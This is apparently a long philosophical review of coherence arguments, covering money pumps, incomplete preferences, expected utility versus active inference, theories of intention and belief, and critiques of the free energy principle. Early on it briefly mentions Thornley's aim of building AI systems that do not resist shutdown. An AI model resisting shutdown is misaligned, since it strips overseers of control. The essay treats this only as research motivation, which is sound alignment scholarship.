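Two friends, as a pair, prefer pepperoni to mushroom but can't compare either with anchovy. They have mushroom, and someone offers to swap it for anchovy, and later to swap anchovy for pepperoni. The first friend would veto the first swap, and the second friend would veto the second. Both would do better by agreeing in advance to accept both swaps, since each would lose 1 point on one and gain 2 on the other. If one kind of offer is more common, they can randomize how often each friend gives way so that, on average, they get as much anchovy as before, less mushroom and more pepperoni. The agreement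 gives the pair a complete ranking of the toppings.

Thornley replied that an agent who sees both offers coming can accept the anchovy to get the pepperoni, without completing its preferences. An agent who doesn't see them coming won't notice that it has missed anything, so it feels no pressure to change. However, a designer or a training process might detect this and complete the agent's preferences. Even then, the benefit depends on which offers are likely. Suppose an agent has no preference between A and B, and is equally likely to face a situation where choosing B leads to an improved A and one where choosing A leads to an improved B. Making the agent always choose A, or always choose B, leaves its chance of missing the improvement at one half.

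Others suspected that an agent following Thornley's policy would eventually look as if its preferences were complete. If the collector has refused the egg on one day and the album on another, the policy stops her from ever paying a dollar for either, much as if she valued them equally. But if she followed the policy all her life, it would sometimes rule out every option, such as when she had to choose between the egg less a dollar and the album less a dollar. The policy seems to make sense only within a single series of offers, so the gap in her preferences can persist from one series to the next.

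Thornley cares about the gaps because he hopes designers can use them to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down. If the defence against money pumps works, such a system would not have to become an expected utility maximiser to avoid losing money.

### Whether any behaviour is coherent

Money pumps assume that we know what an agent prefers. The AI researcher Rohin Shah argued that if we infer preferences from behaviour alone, expected utility theory rules out nothing. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates the argument with a creature that just twitches on the ground. Give a value of 1 to the exact history of twitches that it produces and 0 to every other history. The creature then maximises expected utility with every twitch. Similarly, an airline that sells someone a flight to Paris and then a flight home has not pumped money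 from her, because she may have wanted to visit Paris. (Critics of the free energy principle make a parallel charge of triviality.)

In the comments on Grace's post, Shah explained that he was objecting to the step from "intelligent" to "has goals". He thinks the usual argument for maximising expected utility works if we assume that an agent cares about fairly simple things. But the assumption that it cares about something needs support from outside that argument, such as facts about how people built the agent. He doubted, for example, that the language model GPT-3 cared about anything.

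Grace replies that coherence can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out, and that it depends on what happens inside an agent as well as on what the agent does. Two couples might each be sitting in a parked car, one chatting happily and the other stuck arguing about whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but only the second couple has a conflict to resolve, and resolving it would probably change where their car goes.

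In another of Grace's examples, a software assistant buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, then upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then saves $1 by switching to evenings only. It now pays $6 for no more than it could have had for $5. Some utility function would make this sequence the best one. But if the assistant wants a gym membership, a better membership and more money, and weighs these inconsistently, then both it and the people who make and use it have a reason to change how it chooses. Competition with more coherent agents might also push it to change.

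Grace also expects this pressure to make agents pursue goals more effectively. An agent that sometimes treats a red ball as worth ten blue balls and sometimes fifteen is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop an unrelated desire. It will then waste less, so it will get more of what it wanted before. But the strength of the pressure is unknown, and Grace points out that people still make Allais's incoherent choices after hundreds of thousands of years.

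It is also unclear why an incoherent agent should see the loss as its mistake, a doubt that Grace raises in a footnote. Suppose someone always values an apple at exactly $1 and also at exactly $2. She might buy an apple for $2 and then sell it for $1. She could conclude that she should change her prices, or that losing a dollar does not matter, since she was content with both trades. The inconsistency doesn't by itself favour the first conclusion, though people usually draw it.

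Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected in the comments on Grace's post that nobody has explained what internal preferences are. Grace had suggested in a footnote that something might count as a preference if it tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across many circumstances. Ngo replied that this again defines preferences by behaviour, so Shah's argument still applies. He thought the claim that agents with weak goals have reason to become expected utility maximisers had no clear meaning for real agents, rather than that it was false.

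Ngo compared utility to health points in video games. One could prove theorems about health points, and real people die if they suffer enough damage, but it doesn't follow that health points describe a human body. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that such theorems would be a great advance if they helped doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed, but said they would be a poor guide to designing an artificial liver. Expected utility might likewise be useful for comparing an agent's options but of little use for understanding how the agent's mind works or will develop.

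Shah and Grace ended close to agreement. They thought coherence could push an agent with weak, conflicting goals towards pursuing some of them consistently, but probably has no such effect on systems without goals.

### A coin flip that breaks independence

Part of Ngo's objection does not apply to an agent built on active inference, because its designer writes down its preference distribution. We can therefore check whether the agent's choices satisfy the axioms without guessing its preferences, and they violate independence. The derivation below uses Kuhn's formula for risk, though Kuhn does not draw this conclusion.

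If an agent can observe outcomes fully, there is no ambiguity, so the expected free energy G of an action equals its risk, the KL divergence of the predicted outcomes from the preferred ones. Suppose a robot diner's preference distribution gives 0.5 to soup and 0.5 to salad. Getting soup for certain has a G of 1 × ln(1/0.5) = ln 2, or about 0.69, and so does getting salad for certain. A fair coin flip between them matches the preference distribution exactly, so its G is 0. Lower G is better, so the robot strictly prefers the flip to either dish.

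No expected utility maximiser could have this preference, because the expected utility of a flip always lies between the utilities of its two prizes. The preference also leads to a reversal that independence forbids. The robot prefers the flip to soup, but suppose it is offered only a half chance of getting either option, and gets salad otherwise. The flip becomes a 0.25 chance of soup and a 0.75 chance of salad, with a G of 0.13. The soup becomes an even chance of each dish, with a G of 0, so the robot now prefers the half chance of soup to the half chance of the flip.

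The robot prefers the flip because it gains 0.69 nats of information, even though it cannot use that information. The hungry traveller chose the café on her last day in town for the same reason.

Now suppose each pound the robot spends adds 0.1 to G, and a waiter will flip the coin for £1. The robot has soup, and paying for a flip lowers G from 0.69 to 0.1, so it pays. Once the coin has landed, the robot has one dish for certain again. If it re-evaluates its options after each flip, it will keep paying. After ten flips it has spent £10 and still has either soup or salad. If it keeps to its first plan of flipping once and eating whatever comes up, it pays £1 and stops.

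Foresight also limits the damage. If the robot knows there will be exactly ten offers, it can see that it will accept the last one. That makes the earlier flips pointless, so it pays only once. But the pump against the Allais gambler works on the robot too. Suppose it already has a free flip, and the waiter will offer a second free flip if the coin lands on soup. The robot knows it would accept, which gives it a 0.25 chance of soup and a G of 0.13. Paying £1 to have the waiter withdraw the second offer lowers G to 0.1, so the robot pays, although it could have refused the second flip without paying.

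Whether the first £1 is wasted depends on what it means to prefer soup and salad equally. An expected utility maximiser with this preference gets the same utility from either dish, so it gains nothing by paying to choose between them at random. The active inference agent aims for an even chance of each, and the £1 buys that. People sometimes want a random choice too. A mother with one treat and two children may prefer tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child. But she won't toss again after one child has won, because she remembers that the other has had a fair chance. The robot will pay again unless its design makes it keep to its plan or remember the first flip.

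This counts against Wilson and colleagues' claim that odd behaviour in an active inference agent never comes from the way it chooses. The robot has correct beliefs about the coin and ordinary preferences, but it pays repeatedly because of how it scores its options. Wilson and colleagues could reply that the robot is "rational" in their sense, because each payment follows from its model and preferences. But being rational in that sense does not protect an agent from money pumps.

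### When the two theories choose alike

Some proponents of active inference claim that it contains expected utility theory as a special case. Kuhn tests this claim with the example of a paraglider who wants to fly from as high as possible and must choose between two mountains. The paraglider has a 0.6 chance of reaching the 1 km summit of the safer mountain, and a 0.4 chance of reaching the 1.5 km summit of the riskier one. A paraglider who fails on either mountain ends up in a chasm at height 0.

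| | Safer path | Riskier path |
|---|---|---|
| Average height (km) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Average square root of height | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Average square of height | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| G, up to a constant | −1.27 | −1.27 |

An expected utility maximiser avoids the risk if its utility is the square root of height and seeks it if its utility is the square of height. The active inference agent is indifferent because Kuhn sets the logarithms of its preferences equal to the heights plus a constant, and the two paths have the same average height and the same entropy.

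The result in this example depends on how height enters the preference distribution. If we set the log probabilities equal to the square roots of the heights instead, the active inference agent also takes the safer path. Kuhn accepts that the two theories can use the same preference distribution if active inference lets each agent have its own utility function, but doubts that this fits active inference's physical outlook.

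The coin flip is harder to dismiss. Whenever a preference distribution gives probability to more than one outcome, a lottery that matches the distribution exactly has a G of 0, which is better than the G of getting any one outcome for certain.

The theories can still agree in many ordinary cases. Kuhn reports that Da Costa, Friston and others showed that active inference can reproduce the choices of an agent that maximises expected reward in fully observed problems, and also in partly observed ones if its inference is exact. Their comparison covers only agents whose utility equals the reward, so it leaves out the risk-averse agents that economists usually study.

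The agreement also depends on how strong the agent's preferences are. Suppose the logarithm of each preference is β times the reward, plus a constant, and that soup has a reward of 1 while salad and bread have a reward of 0. Compared with getting salad for certain, getting soup for certain improves G by β, while a coin flip between salad and bread improves it by 0.69 because of its entropy. At β = 0.5, the agent chooses the flip, even though both outcomes have a reward of 0. At β = 10, it chooses the soup. As β grows, the agent behaves more like a reward maximiser, and the reward it would give up for such a flip shrinks in proportion to 1/β. A designer can therefore make the reward lost by violating independence as small as necessary, but doing so makes the agent less curious.

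### Agents with limited deliberation

Kuhn also finds a closer relative of active inference within economics, in the theory of bounded rationality. This theory studies agents that cannot search all their options thoroughly. In the version that Kuhn uses, an agent starts with a default distribution P over outcomes, and deliberation can move it to a better distribution Q, but only at a cost. The agent maximises

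(average utility under Q) − (1/β) × KL(Q ‖ P)

A low β puts a heavy penalty on deliberation. Suppose two outcomes have utilities of 1 and 0 and are equally likely by default. At β = 1, the best trade-off gives the better outcome a probability of 0.73, a shift of 0.11 nats from the default. At β = 5, the probability rises to 0.99 and the shift to 0.65 nats. An agent with unlimited time would make the better outcome certain.

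Kuhn then treats this best distribution as a goal and has the agent choose the action whose outcomes are closest to it in KL divergence. In fully observed problems, an active inference agent with the same target distribution chooses in exactly the same way. The argument relies heavily on Kuhn's assumption that all actions share a single target. Normally the best distribution depends on which action the agent takes, because each action has its own default outcomes. Kuhn also doesn't compare how much computation the two methods need, so the equivalence doesn't show that active inference agents save effort by choosing this way.

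The result doesn't make active inference agents any safer from money pumps. A bounded agent whose target distribution gives 0.5 each to soup and salad also prefers the coin flip, and will pay for flips in the same way.

Bounded agents and active inference agents differ slightly in partly observed problems. Kuhn shows that the bounded agent's score is the expected free energy minus the ambiguity, so when preferences are about observations, the score is just the risk. The traveller's canteen and new café had the same risk, so a bounded agent would be indifferent between them, while an active inference agent chooses the café.

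## Whether having beliefs and intentions requires a tendency towards coherence

A money pump works only if the shopper really has the cyclic preferences that the trader exploits. Several philosophers have argued that a creature that was too incoherent would have no beliefs, preferences or intentions at all. If they are right, agents need some coherence whether or not anyone could exploit them.

### Interpreting an agent

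Donald Davidson's argument starts from how people work out what others think. In an example from Worsnip's *What is (in)coherence?* (2018), Tim intends to drink a beer and heads for the fridge, so an observer concludes that he believes there is beer in it. Tim might instead believe that the fridge is empty and the only beer is in the garage, and be heading for the fridge anyway. The observer dismisses this possibility only by assuming that Tim's beliefs and intentions fit together. The argument generalises from such cases:

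1. To have a belief or desire is for the best interpretation of one's words and behaviour to include it.
2. Any piece of behaviour is compatible with endless combinations of beliefs and desires.
3. An interpreter can choose among them only by assuming that the creature's attitudes largely fit together.
4. So a creature whose attitudes no interpreter could largely fit together has no beliefs or desires.

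Davidson's critics often take him to mean that people mostly believe what is true and do what they should. Worsnip doubts that he meant this, and the argument doesn't depend on it. The observer can still tell what Tim believes even if Tim should be at a child support hearing and only vaguely remembers buying the beer.

The first premise is a form of interpretivism, which Chalmers describes in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism* as assigning a subject the mental states that best rationalise its actions, given certain constraints. Without those constraints, even the creature that twitches on the ground would have coherent goals, because some utility function fits all its twitches. The fourth step would then exclude nothing.

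The robot diner that pays for coin flips gives a reason to doubt the first premise. Its designer gave it equal preferences for soup and salad, and no other preferences. An interpreter who assumed that its choices fit expected utility theory would conclude that it enjoys gambling. If the designer is right that it doesn't, then the robot's attitudes depend on its internal workings, and an interpreter's need to assume coherence doesn't show that the agent is coherent.

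Wilson and colleagues take their definition of agency from Davidson, but they identify beliefs and desires by looking inside the agent. An agent's beliefs are the probabilities it assigns to hidden states, and its desires are its preference distribution. An observer who can inspect both doesn't need to assume that they cohere.

Daniel Dennett's version of the argument is about prediction. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he discusses playing chess against a computer. Nobody could work out its next move from its circuits in time, so a sensible opponent asks which move would be best for a player who wants to win. Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance, which means ascribing to a system the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation and predicting that it will act rationally. If the computer's moves had nothing to do with winning, this method would fail, and the opponent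 would have to study the program.

Useful predictions don't require complete coherence, though. Anyone who knows the shopper's three preferences can predict her choice between any two fruits, even though the preferences form a cycle. Only a choice among all three is hard to predict. Davidson's and Dennett's arguments also concern how coherent an agent's attitudes are, so a creature whose attitudes happened to agree would satisfy both philosophers even if it had no way of repairing a conflict.

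### Unifying oneself in order to act

In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Christine Korsgaard argues that agents have to work for their coherence. She starts from the idea that an action, unlike a hiccup, is something the whole person does. Suppose a woman wants to finish a report and also wants to go to a party. If the stronger urge simply moves her legs, the urge has produced the movement and she hasn't acted. To act, she must step back from both urges and choose on a principle she accepts as her own. The principle must also apply to other occasions, because if she adopted a new one for every urge, nothing would distinguish her from a heap of urges. She therefore has to unify herself to act, and keep doing so as new desires arise.

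The obvious objection is that divided people act all the time. A smoker who lights a cigarette against her better judgement still lights it herself. Korsgaard replies that action comes in degrees, and that a choice is more fully an action the better it unifies the agent. This weakens the conclusion, since an agent then needs unity only to act fully. Korsgaard also counts animals as agents and thinks their instincts serve as their principles, so some agents are unified without having to seek unity. Finally, the unity she describes concerns the will, so two contradictory beliefs about Roman history need not divide an agent over whether to go to a party.

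### A tendency built into intentions and beliefs

Worsnip's account comes closest to saying that agents must seek coherence. It counts attitudes as incoherent when a person who holds them has a built-in tendency to give up at least one under "full transparency", which means that she knows and consciously believes that she has all of them, without deceiving herself or keeping them in separate mental compartments. She doesn't have to recognise that they break any rule. Absences, such as the lack of an intention, also count as attitudes here.

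The tendency towards coherence must come from the attitudes themselves. In *What (in)coherence is not*, Fink gives the example of someone who fears obesity and notices that he intends to eat both butter and sugar. He may drop one of these intentions, but he would do so because of the fear, so the two intentions are not incoherent.

Worsnip's main example is about an intention and a belief about how to carry it out. Suppose Maya finds out that her friend's partner is cheating on her.

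1. She intends to tell her friend herself.
2. She believes that she can do so only by calling today.
3. She does not intend to call today.

We can easily imagine Maya in this state if she avoids thinking about the first two together, perhaps because the call would be awkward. But suppose she considers all three and announces that she absolutely intends to tell her friend, that this requires a call today, and that she has no intention of calling. Worsnip thinks this sounds like a joke. If she were serious, we would conclude that she merely wishes her friend knew. Someone who really intends to tell the friend will feel pressure to call, give up on telling her, or reconsider whether a call is the only way.

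The argument is that every theory of mind has to distinguish intending from wishing, and a tendency towards coherence is part of the difference. A person can wish for something for years while knowingly doing nothing about it. So anyone who has intentions has this tendency.

Worsnip argues the same about belief, using the example of Fabian, who thinks women find him extremely attractive but half admits that his evidence is poor. Whenever he starts to doubt it, he goes for a drive with loud music on until he forgets the doubt. Worsnip's point is that if Fabian could calmly accept that all the evidence was against him and still feel no pull to change his mind, his opinion would be a fantasy or a hope rather than a belief.

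Preferences work similarly. A philosopher planning his Saturday prefers writing an article to volunteering at a shelter, volunteering to watching television, and watching television to writing the article. He first compares writing with volunteering and rules out volunteering, then compares writing with television and spends the day watching television. His preferences form a cycle, but he never notices because he never compares television with volunteering. Cyclic preferences might also seem defective because they can't settle a choice among all three options. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, replies that what someone prefers between two options need not determine what they prefer when all three are available.

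This argument gives agents a tendency to repair conflicts, which Davidson's argument did not.

### Objections to Worsnip's account

A weak-willed person can think quite clearly that she ought to give most of her earnings to charity and still not intend to. Worsnip answers that incoherence comes in degrees. A judgement about what one ought to do carries some pressure to form the intention, but other motives can block it. Kiesewetter reports in *Review of Fitting Things Together* that Worsnip, in his 2021 book, is willing to accept, if necessary, that such weakness is not incoherent at all. That would be surprising, since many philosophers treat weakness of will as a standard example of irrationality.

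Some philosophers believe that some contradictions are true, and one of them might claim to believe both a statement and its negation. Worsnip finds it hard to make sense of someone really holding both beliefs while aware of both. He adds that anyone who can make sense of this probably doesn't think the person is incoherent. He also points out that, on any theory of belief, what people say about their own minds is sometimes wrong.

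This reply protects the account from counterexamples, but it also limits what we can learn from the account. If people in an experiment calmly kept two conflicting attitudes, Worsnip could say that at least one of them was not a full belief or intention. He accepts that his claims are about how to interpret such observations and do not predict them. It is then a separate, empirical question how many of the states we ordinarily call beliefs come with the tendency. The philosopher Grace Helton cites research suggesting that people keep many beliefs despite excellent evidence against them, and she notes that excluding all of these from the class of beliefs would be a drawback. Helton's own, weaker requirement is that a person must be capable of revising a belief rationally.

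Fullhart and Martinez (2023), in *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability*, object that the account is circular. When Maya sees her three attitudes together, she reasons that something has to change, rather than just finding that one of them fades. She presumably reasons this way because she sees that the attitudes conflict. Since the incoherence explains the tendency, the tendency cannot also explain what incoherence is.

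They propose that attitudes are coherent when it is logically possible for someone to have exactly those attitudes while every belief is true and every intention is carried out. Suppose Maya intends to tell her friend something but doesn't intend to call, and believes that she won't tell her friend unless she now intends to call. If her belief is true, she won't carry out her intention to tell her friend, so her attitudes are incoherent.

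On this view, a creature's attitudes could be incoherent even if it had no tendency to change them. But Fullhart and Martinez agree that Worsnip has found a feature that incoherent attitudes share. They object to defining incoherence by this tendency, and agents could have the tendency even if that objection is right.

Fink objects to the idea of full transparency. Suppose a man intends to fix his car but has no belief about whether he intends to. Becoming fully aware of this would give him the missing belief, so the combination would disappear before anyone could see whether he would keep it. Worsnip could loosen the definition so that people can be aware of an attitude without believing that they have it. But Fink argues that the account would then imply that it is incoherent to have any attitude without believing that one has it, which is absurd. The problem affects only unusual combinations,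 but it shows that becoming aware of one's attitudes can change which attitudes one has.

### Doing what one expects to do

J. David Velleman traces agency to a desire for self-understanding. In *Practical Reflection* (1989), he describes someone walking up Fifth Avenue who suddenly cannot remember why, and who stops to think. Velleman's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People want to know what they are doing and to understand why.
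2. The surest way to know is to do what they already expect to do, and the surest way to understand is to expect only actions that fit their desires, habits and character.
3. So someone who expects to walk home has an extra motive to walk home, and the expectation helps to make itself true.
4. An intention is an expectation of this kind, and a reason for an action is something that would make sense of it.

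An agent is therefore always under some pressure to bring its actions, expectations and self-image into agreement.

In active inference, agents also act by making their own predictions come true, which *Mapping Husserlian phenomenology onto active inference* (2022) calls a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy. In Friston's *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), an agent infers which plan it is following, using prior beliefs supplied by expected free energy.

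In the simplest version, the prior probability of each plan is proportional to exp(−G). For the hungry traveller, G was 0.765 for the canteen and 0.154 for the new café, so she starts with a credence of 0.65 that she will go to the café. If she then finds herself on the harbour road, which she would take 90% of the time on the way to the café and 30% of the time on the way to the canteen, her credence rises to 0.85. Like the walker on Fifth Avenue, she learns what she is doing partly by watching herself.

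| | Velleman | Active inference |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | An expectation that helps to make itself true | A belief about which plan one is following |
| Why the agent fulfils it | It wants to understand itself | Acting on it minimises free energy |
| Other goals | Ordinary desires | The preference distribution |
| What favours an action | It would make sense to the agent | Its expected free energy is low |
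| Self-concept | An idea of one's own traits and motives | A model of what one's plans would lead to |

The most important differences are in the last two rows. A rat in a T-maze can choose the plan with the lowest expected free energy without any idea of why that plan makes sense. Friston says only that such agents "will appear to" have elemental beliefs about a self that acts. Velleman's agents need a much richer idea of themselves.

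In *The self-evidencing agent*, Hohwy brings the two closer together. He identifies the self with the part of an agent's model that represents causes within the agent, and he argues that people can act to confirm, clarify or change this part. A woman who thinks of herself as generous might leave a large tip partly to confirm that she is. But Hohwy derives this view from a principle meant to describe every self-organising thing, while Velleman's desire for self-understanding belongs only to creatures that can wonder what they are doing.

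Ratoff's *Radical Cognitivism about Practical Reason* (2023) links the two theories indirectly. It defends the view that intentions and even desires are beliefs, and that deciding what to do is predicting what one will do. Ratoff calls the similarities with Velleman's view deep, since both treat intentions as predictions that move the agent to act. Velleman, however, keeps desires as a separate kind of state that gives people reasons of its own. In a footnote, Ratoff adds that Friston's picture of the mind, taken at face value, seems to imply radical cognitivism.

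*Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (2024), however, argues that models using expected free energy began a new branch of the theory, named after David Hume, who treated beliefs and desires as distinct. Wilson and colleagues also say that active inference preserves the distinction. On their reading, active inference is closer to Velleman's view than to Ratoff's.

If intentions are predictions, an agent with coherent probabilities automatically has some coherence in its plans. Suppose Maya has a credence of 0.9 that she will tell her friend, and is certain that this requires calling today. To be coherent, her credence that she will call today must be at least 0.9. If a confident prediction of this kind is an intention, she intends the means as well as the end.

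But people often intend things they doubt they will manage. In Davidson's example, a man presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies at once, unsure whether the marks are getting through. If Maya has a credence of only 0.4 that she will bring herself to tell her friend, the laws of probability require only a credence of 0.4 that she will call, and she can have that credence without intending to call. Ratoff assumes that defenders of the view can answer such cases.

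Many predictions about oneself are not intentions. Ratoff discusses a guest who knows from experience that he will offend his host. Ratoff denies that this evidence gives the guest a reason to offend him. On Ratoff's view, evidence counts as a reason only if it concerns what the person will do as an end or as a means to an end, and if it leads to the action in the right way.

Self-understanding can conflict with coherent planning. A man who thinks of himself as a quitter might find it intelligible to abandon his diet on the third day, although he still intends to lose weight and believes only the diet will work.

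### Whether there is any reason to be coherent

Niko Kolodny's *Why Be Rational?* (2005) asks whether anyone has a reason to be coherent as such. Suppose a man intends to count every blade of grass on his lawn and believes this means kneeling all weekend. If his intention gave him a reason to kneel, he could create reasons for pointless activities just by deciding to do them. Perhaps coherence only gives him a reason to either kneel or give up the plan. But he already has a good reason to give it up, because the counting is pointless. Kolodny later argued that coherence matters only as a by-product of responding properly to reasons like this one.

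Worsnip replies that coherence affects which options people consider. As Way explains, someone who must fly to reach a conference in Auckland considers attending and flying, or doing neither. Worsnip thinks they have a reason to leave out intending to attend without intending to fly, because that combination is incoherent. Way suggests a simpler explanation, that they cannot attend without flying. Kiesewetter compares coherence to grammar. People usually have reasons to follow grammatical rules, such as wanting others to understand them, but the rules don't seem to provide reasons by themselves. Rosa's *Coherence and Knowability* argues that incoherent attitudes are a problem because they cannot all amount to knowledge. That would give people who want knowledge a reason to avoid incoherence, but the reason would come from the value of knowledge.

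Kolodny's doubt that we have a reason to be coherent seems reasonable, but it doesn't show that agents lack a tendency towards coherence. People tend to blink when something flies at their eyes, whether or not they have a reason to blink on that occasion. Worsnip (2018) takes no firm position on whether anyone has a reason to be coherent, and his argument about intention would still hold if nobody did.

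### Why be an agent?

Korsgaard and Velleman want to establish more than a psychological tendency. Both are constitutivists, who hope to explain why moral norms bind us by appealing to features that make something an agent (Leffler 2019). David Enoch objected in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006) that a person could accept everything they say about agency and reply that she is content to be a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but lacks the aim that agency supposedly requires. Similarly, someone who moves chess pieces without trying to checkmate her opponent may not be playing chess, but that doesn't give her a reason to start playing.

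Velleman and Luca Ferrero reply that people cannot give up agency the way they can give up chess, because even asking for a reason to be an agent is something that agents do. Enoch answered in 2011 that being unable to leave a game does not give anyone a reason to care about winning it. His answer is convincing about reasons, but it doesn't refute the claim that agents must have a certain aim.

The objection also raises the question of whether a shmagent could be as capable as an agent. A creature might have "shmintentions", which work like intentions except that it feels no pressure when it sees that it has neglected the means. In Maya's position, with no other way of getting itself to call, it would see that it had to call but wouldn't, and its friend would not be told. It would fail at most things that take more than one step.

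An agent that wants to achieve anything complicated needs some process that matches means to ends. Revising attitudes after noticing a conflict is one such process, but there are others. A planning program, for example, can select each step automatically, so that it never has a goal without the means to it. The need for such a process comes from what success requires, so the argument applies to capable systems whether or not they meet any definition of an agent.

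### Some coherence without all of it

Christopher Cherniak's standard of minimal rationality requires much less than perfect coherence. Someone with certain beliefs and desires must do some, but not necessarily all, of the things that those beliefs and desires make appropriate, including drawing some useful inferences and removing some inconsistencies. If a woman's supposed belief that it was raining never affected what she did or what else she concluded, it would not be a belief. But no brain could find every inconsistency, as Cherniak's calculation about truth tables showed.

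One of Cherniak's examples is a man who holds a lit match over a petrol tank to see whether it is empty. He knows that petrol burns and that the match is lit, and he doesn't want to die. He has failed to connect these beliefs, but nobody would conclude that he has no beliefs about petrol. Cherniak's standard is vague about how many such failures a believer can have, but it allows some and rules out failing every time.

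It also fits Worsnip's account, in which the tendency operates only on attitudes that a person considers together. Nobody can consider every combination of their beliefs, so an agent can reliably tend to repair the conflicts it notices and still be far from coherent overall.

More attention might not close this gap. The author in the preface paradox believes each of 300 claims and also believes that at least one of them is false. If she could hold all 301 beliefs in mind at once, she would see that they cannot all be true, but she might feel no pressure to give any of them up, since each is well supported. By Worsnip's test, her beliefs would then be coherent despite being logically inconsistent. If she instead believed just one claim and its denial, she would feel strong pressure to give one up. So the tendency that comes with having beliefs might help an agent remove contradictions between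 a few beliefs without pushing it towards logical consistency across everything it believes.

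## Whether everything that persists must minimise free energy

Money-pump arguments apply only to agents that trade, and Worsnip's argument applies only to creatures with beliefs or intentions. The free energy principle starts from a weaker premise, that a thing persists and stays distinct from its surroundings. Friston and colleagues take a thing's existence as given and work out what it must do, whereas many theories in biology try to explain what it must do in order to exist. They conclude that such a thing will look as if it holds beliefs about its surroundings and minimises variational free energy. If this followed from physics alone, no agent could be an exception.

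### Four steps from physics to belief

A digital thermometer can illustrate the argument. Its probe follows the outdoor air temperature, and its display follows the probe. Each moves towards the temperature it follows at 1° per hour for every degree of difference. The air drifts back to its normal temperature at the same rate, while random fluctuations keep disturbing it. Temperatures below are in degrees above normal.

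1. Steady state: the system follows fixed rules plus random fluctuations, and the probability of finding it in each state eventually stops changing. Its motion then has two parts. One carries it towards more probable states, which have lower surprise, and the other circulates among equally probable states. This step assumes that a steady state exists, and that the fluctuations follow a bell curve and have no memory.
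2. Markov blanket: a set of boundary states separates the internal states from the external ones, so that anyone who knows the boundary states learns nothing more about the outside from the inside. The boundary consists of sensory states, which the inside does not influence directly, and active states, which the outside does not influence directly. The thermometer seems to fit, with the air outside, the display inside and the probe as a sensory state. This step assumes that many parts of the system have no direct influence on one another, and it restricts how the circulating motion can link the two sides.
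3. Map: each boundary state goes with an average internal state and an average external state. When the probe reads 4°, the air averages 4° and the display averages 3°, so an average display of 3° corresponds to an average air temperature of 4°. This step assumes that different boundary states never share an average internal state. Friston and colleagues add that the number of internal states and the number of active states must each exceed the number of sensory states, so a proper application needs something more complicated than a thermometer.
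4. Belief: we treat each average internal state as encoding a belief about the outside, and define that belief as the exact distribution of external states given the boundary. A display of 3° then encodes the belief that the air is probably around 4°. Because the belief is exact by definition, its divergence from the exact posterior is zero, and free energy equals surprise. The motion towards lower surprise in the first step is therefore also motion towards lower free energy.

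The fourth step is a definition rather than a finding about the display. Friston and colleagues accept that the argument works equally well if we swap inside and outside, in which case the air would encode beliefs about the display.

In the earlier account of perception, the observer who saw the wet street minimised free energy by closing the gap between her credence of 0.3 and the posterior of 0.659. In this derivation, that gap is zero from the start, and only the surprise falls. Friston and colleagues ask whether this process can still fairly be called inference. They reply that the system's most likely path matches that of a Bayesian filter, a standard engineering method for tracking a hidden quantity. Random fluctuations do push the internal states away from the values that encode exact beliefs, and the states then tend to flow back, which is as close as the derivation comes to a system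 that seeks coherence.

### Self-evidencing

Friston often describes this behaviour as "self-evidencing", a term he takes from Hohwy. In Bayesian statistics, the evidence for a model is the probability the model gives to the data, so lower surprise means more evidence. Suppose we treat a person's usual range of states as a model of the kind of creature she is. A body temperature near 37°C is probable under that model, so when she sweats on a hot day and stays near that temperature, she produces evidence for the model. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021), in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*, write that anything that exists is "actively seeking evidence for its existence".

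The same arithmetic applies to a marble in a bowl of syrup that someone keeps shaking. The surprise of the marble's position is 2 nats higher two standard deviations from the bottom than at the bottom. When the marble rolls back, it adds to the evidence that it is the kind of thing that stays near the bottom, but it "seeks" this evidence only in the sense that it rolls downhill.

### Whether the steps hold

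The display gets all its information about the air through the probe, but the probe is not a Markov blanket. Suppose the probe reads 4° and the display reads 6°. The air must have been warmer earlier, and it now averages 0°. If the display reads 0° instead, the air has been warming and averages 8°. So even when we know the probe's reading, we can learn more about the air from the display, because its reading also depends on earlier temperatures.

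Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, identified this gap in Friston's earlier papers. Some of those papers defined a blanket by which parts influence which, and others by statistical independence. They proved that neither condition implies the other. They also gave counterexamples to the central lemma of Friston's 2013 argument, according to which there is always a belief, encoded by the internal states alone, that makes the system's motion a descent on free energy. The lemma becomes true if the belief can also depend on the boundary states, but then it is trivial, because one can set the belief equal to the exact posterior. They left open whether the argument could be repaired. Their criticism does not affect models that assume a free-energy-minimising agent from the start, such as those of the rat in the T-maze.

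In their reply, Friston and colleagues accepted some of these observations but denied that any refuted the principle. They said the principle applies only when both conditions hold, and acknowledged that early versions had not made this explicit. On this reading, it does not apply to the thermometer.

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, studied the simplest suitable class of systems, in which all influences are linear and weak. They found that both conditions hold only in a very narrow range of cases, and that these cases require a symmetry between perception and action that is unusual in living things.

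Aguilera and colleagues also objected to the way the derivation uses averages. On occasions when the probe reads 4°, the display rises by 1° per hour on average. But on one of those occasions, the afternoon when the display reads 6°, it is falling by 2° per hour. The average leaves out the history that determines what a particular system does next. They compared this to saying that animals in a population maximise their offspring on average, which is little help in predicting what one animal will do.

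Defenders disagreed about how much of this to accept. *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima* (Ramstead and Sakthivadivel, 2022) argued that the critics had misinterpreted surprise and free energy, especially where each reaches its minimum. *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (Sakthivadivel, 2022) called the critics' derivations largely correct and agreed that the principle's usual form is inappropriate for certain simple systems. Sakthivadivel conjectured that a version about whole histories would do better.

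*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) develops such a version. It replaces states at one moment with paths over time and no longer assumes a steady state. The thermometer now passes the blanket test, because anyone who has the probe's complete record learns nothing more about the air from the display. But the map from the second half of the argument is still a conjecture, and the paper makes it part of the definition of a "particle", its word for any distinct thing. A system without such a map doesn't count as a particle, so it isn't a counterexample to the principle.

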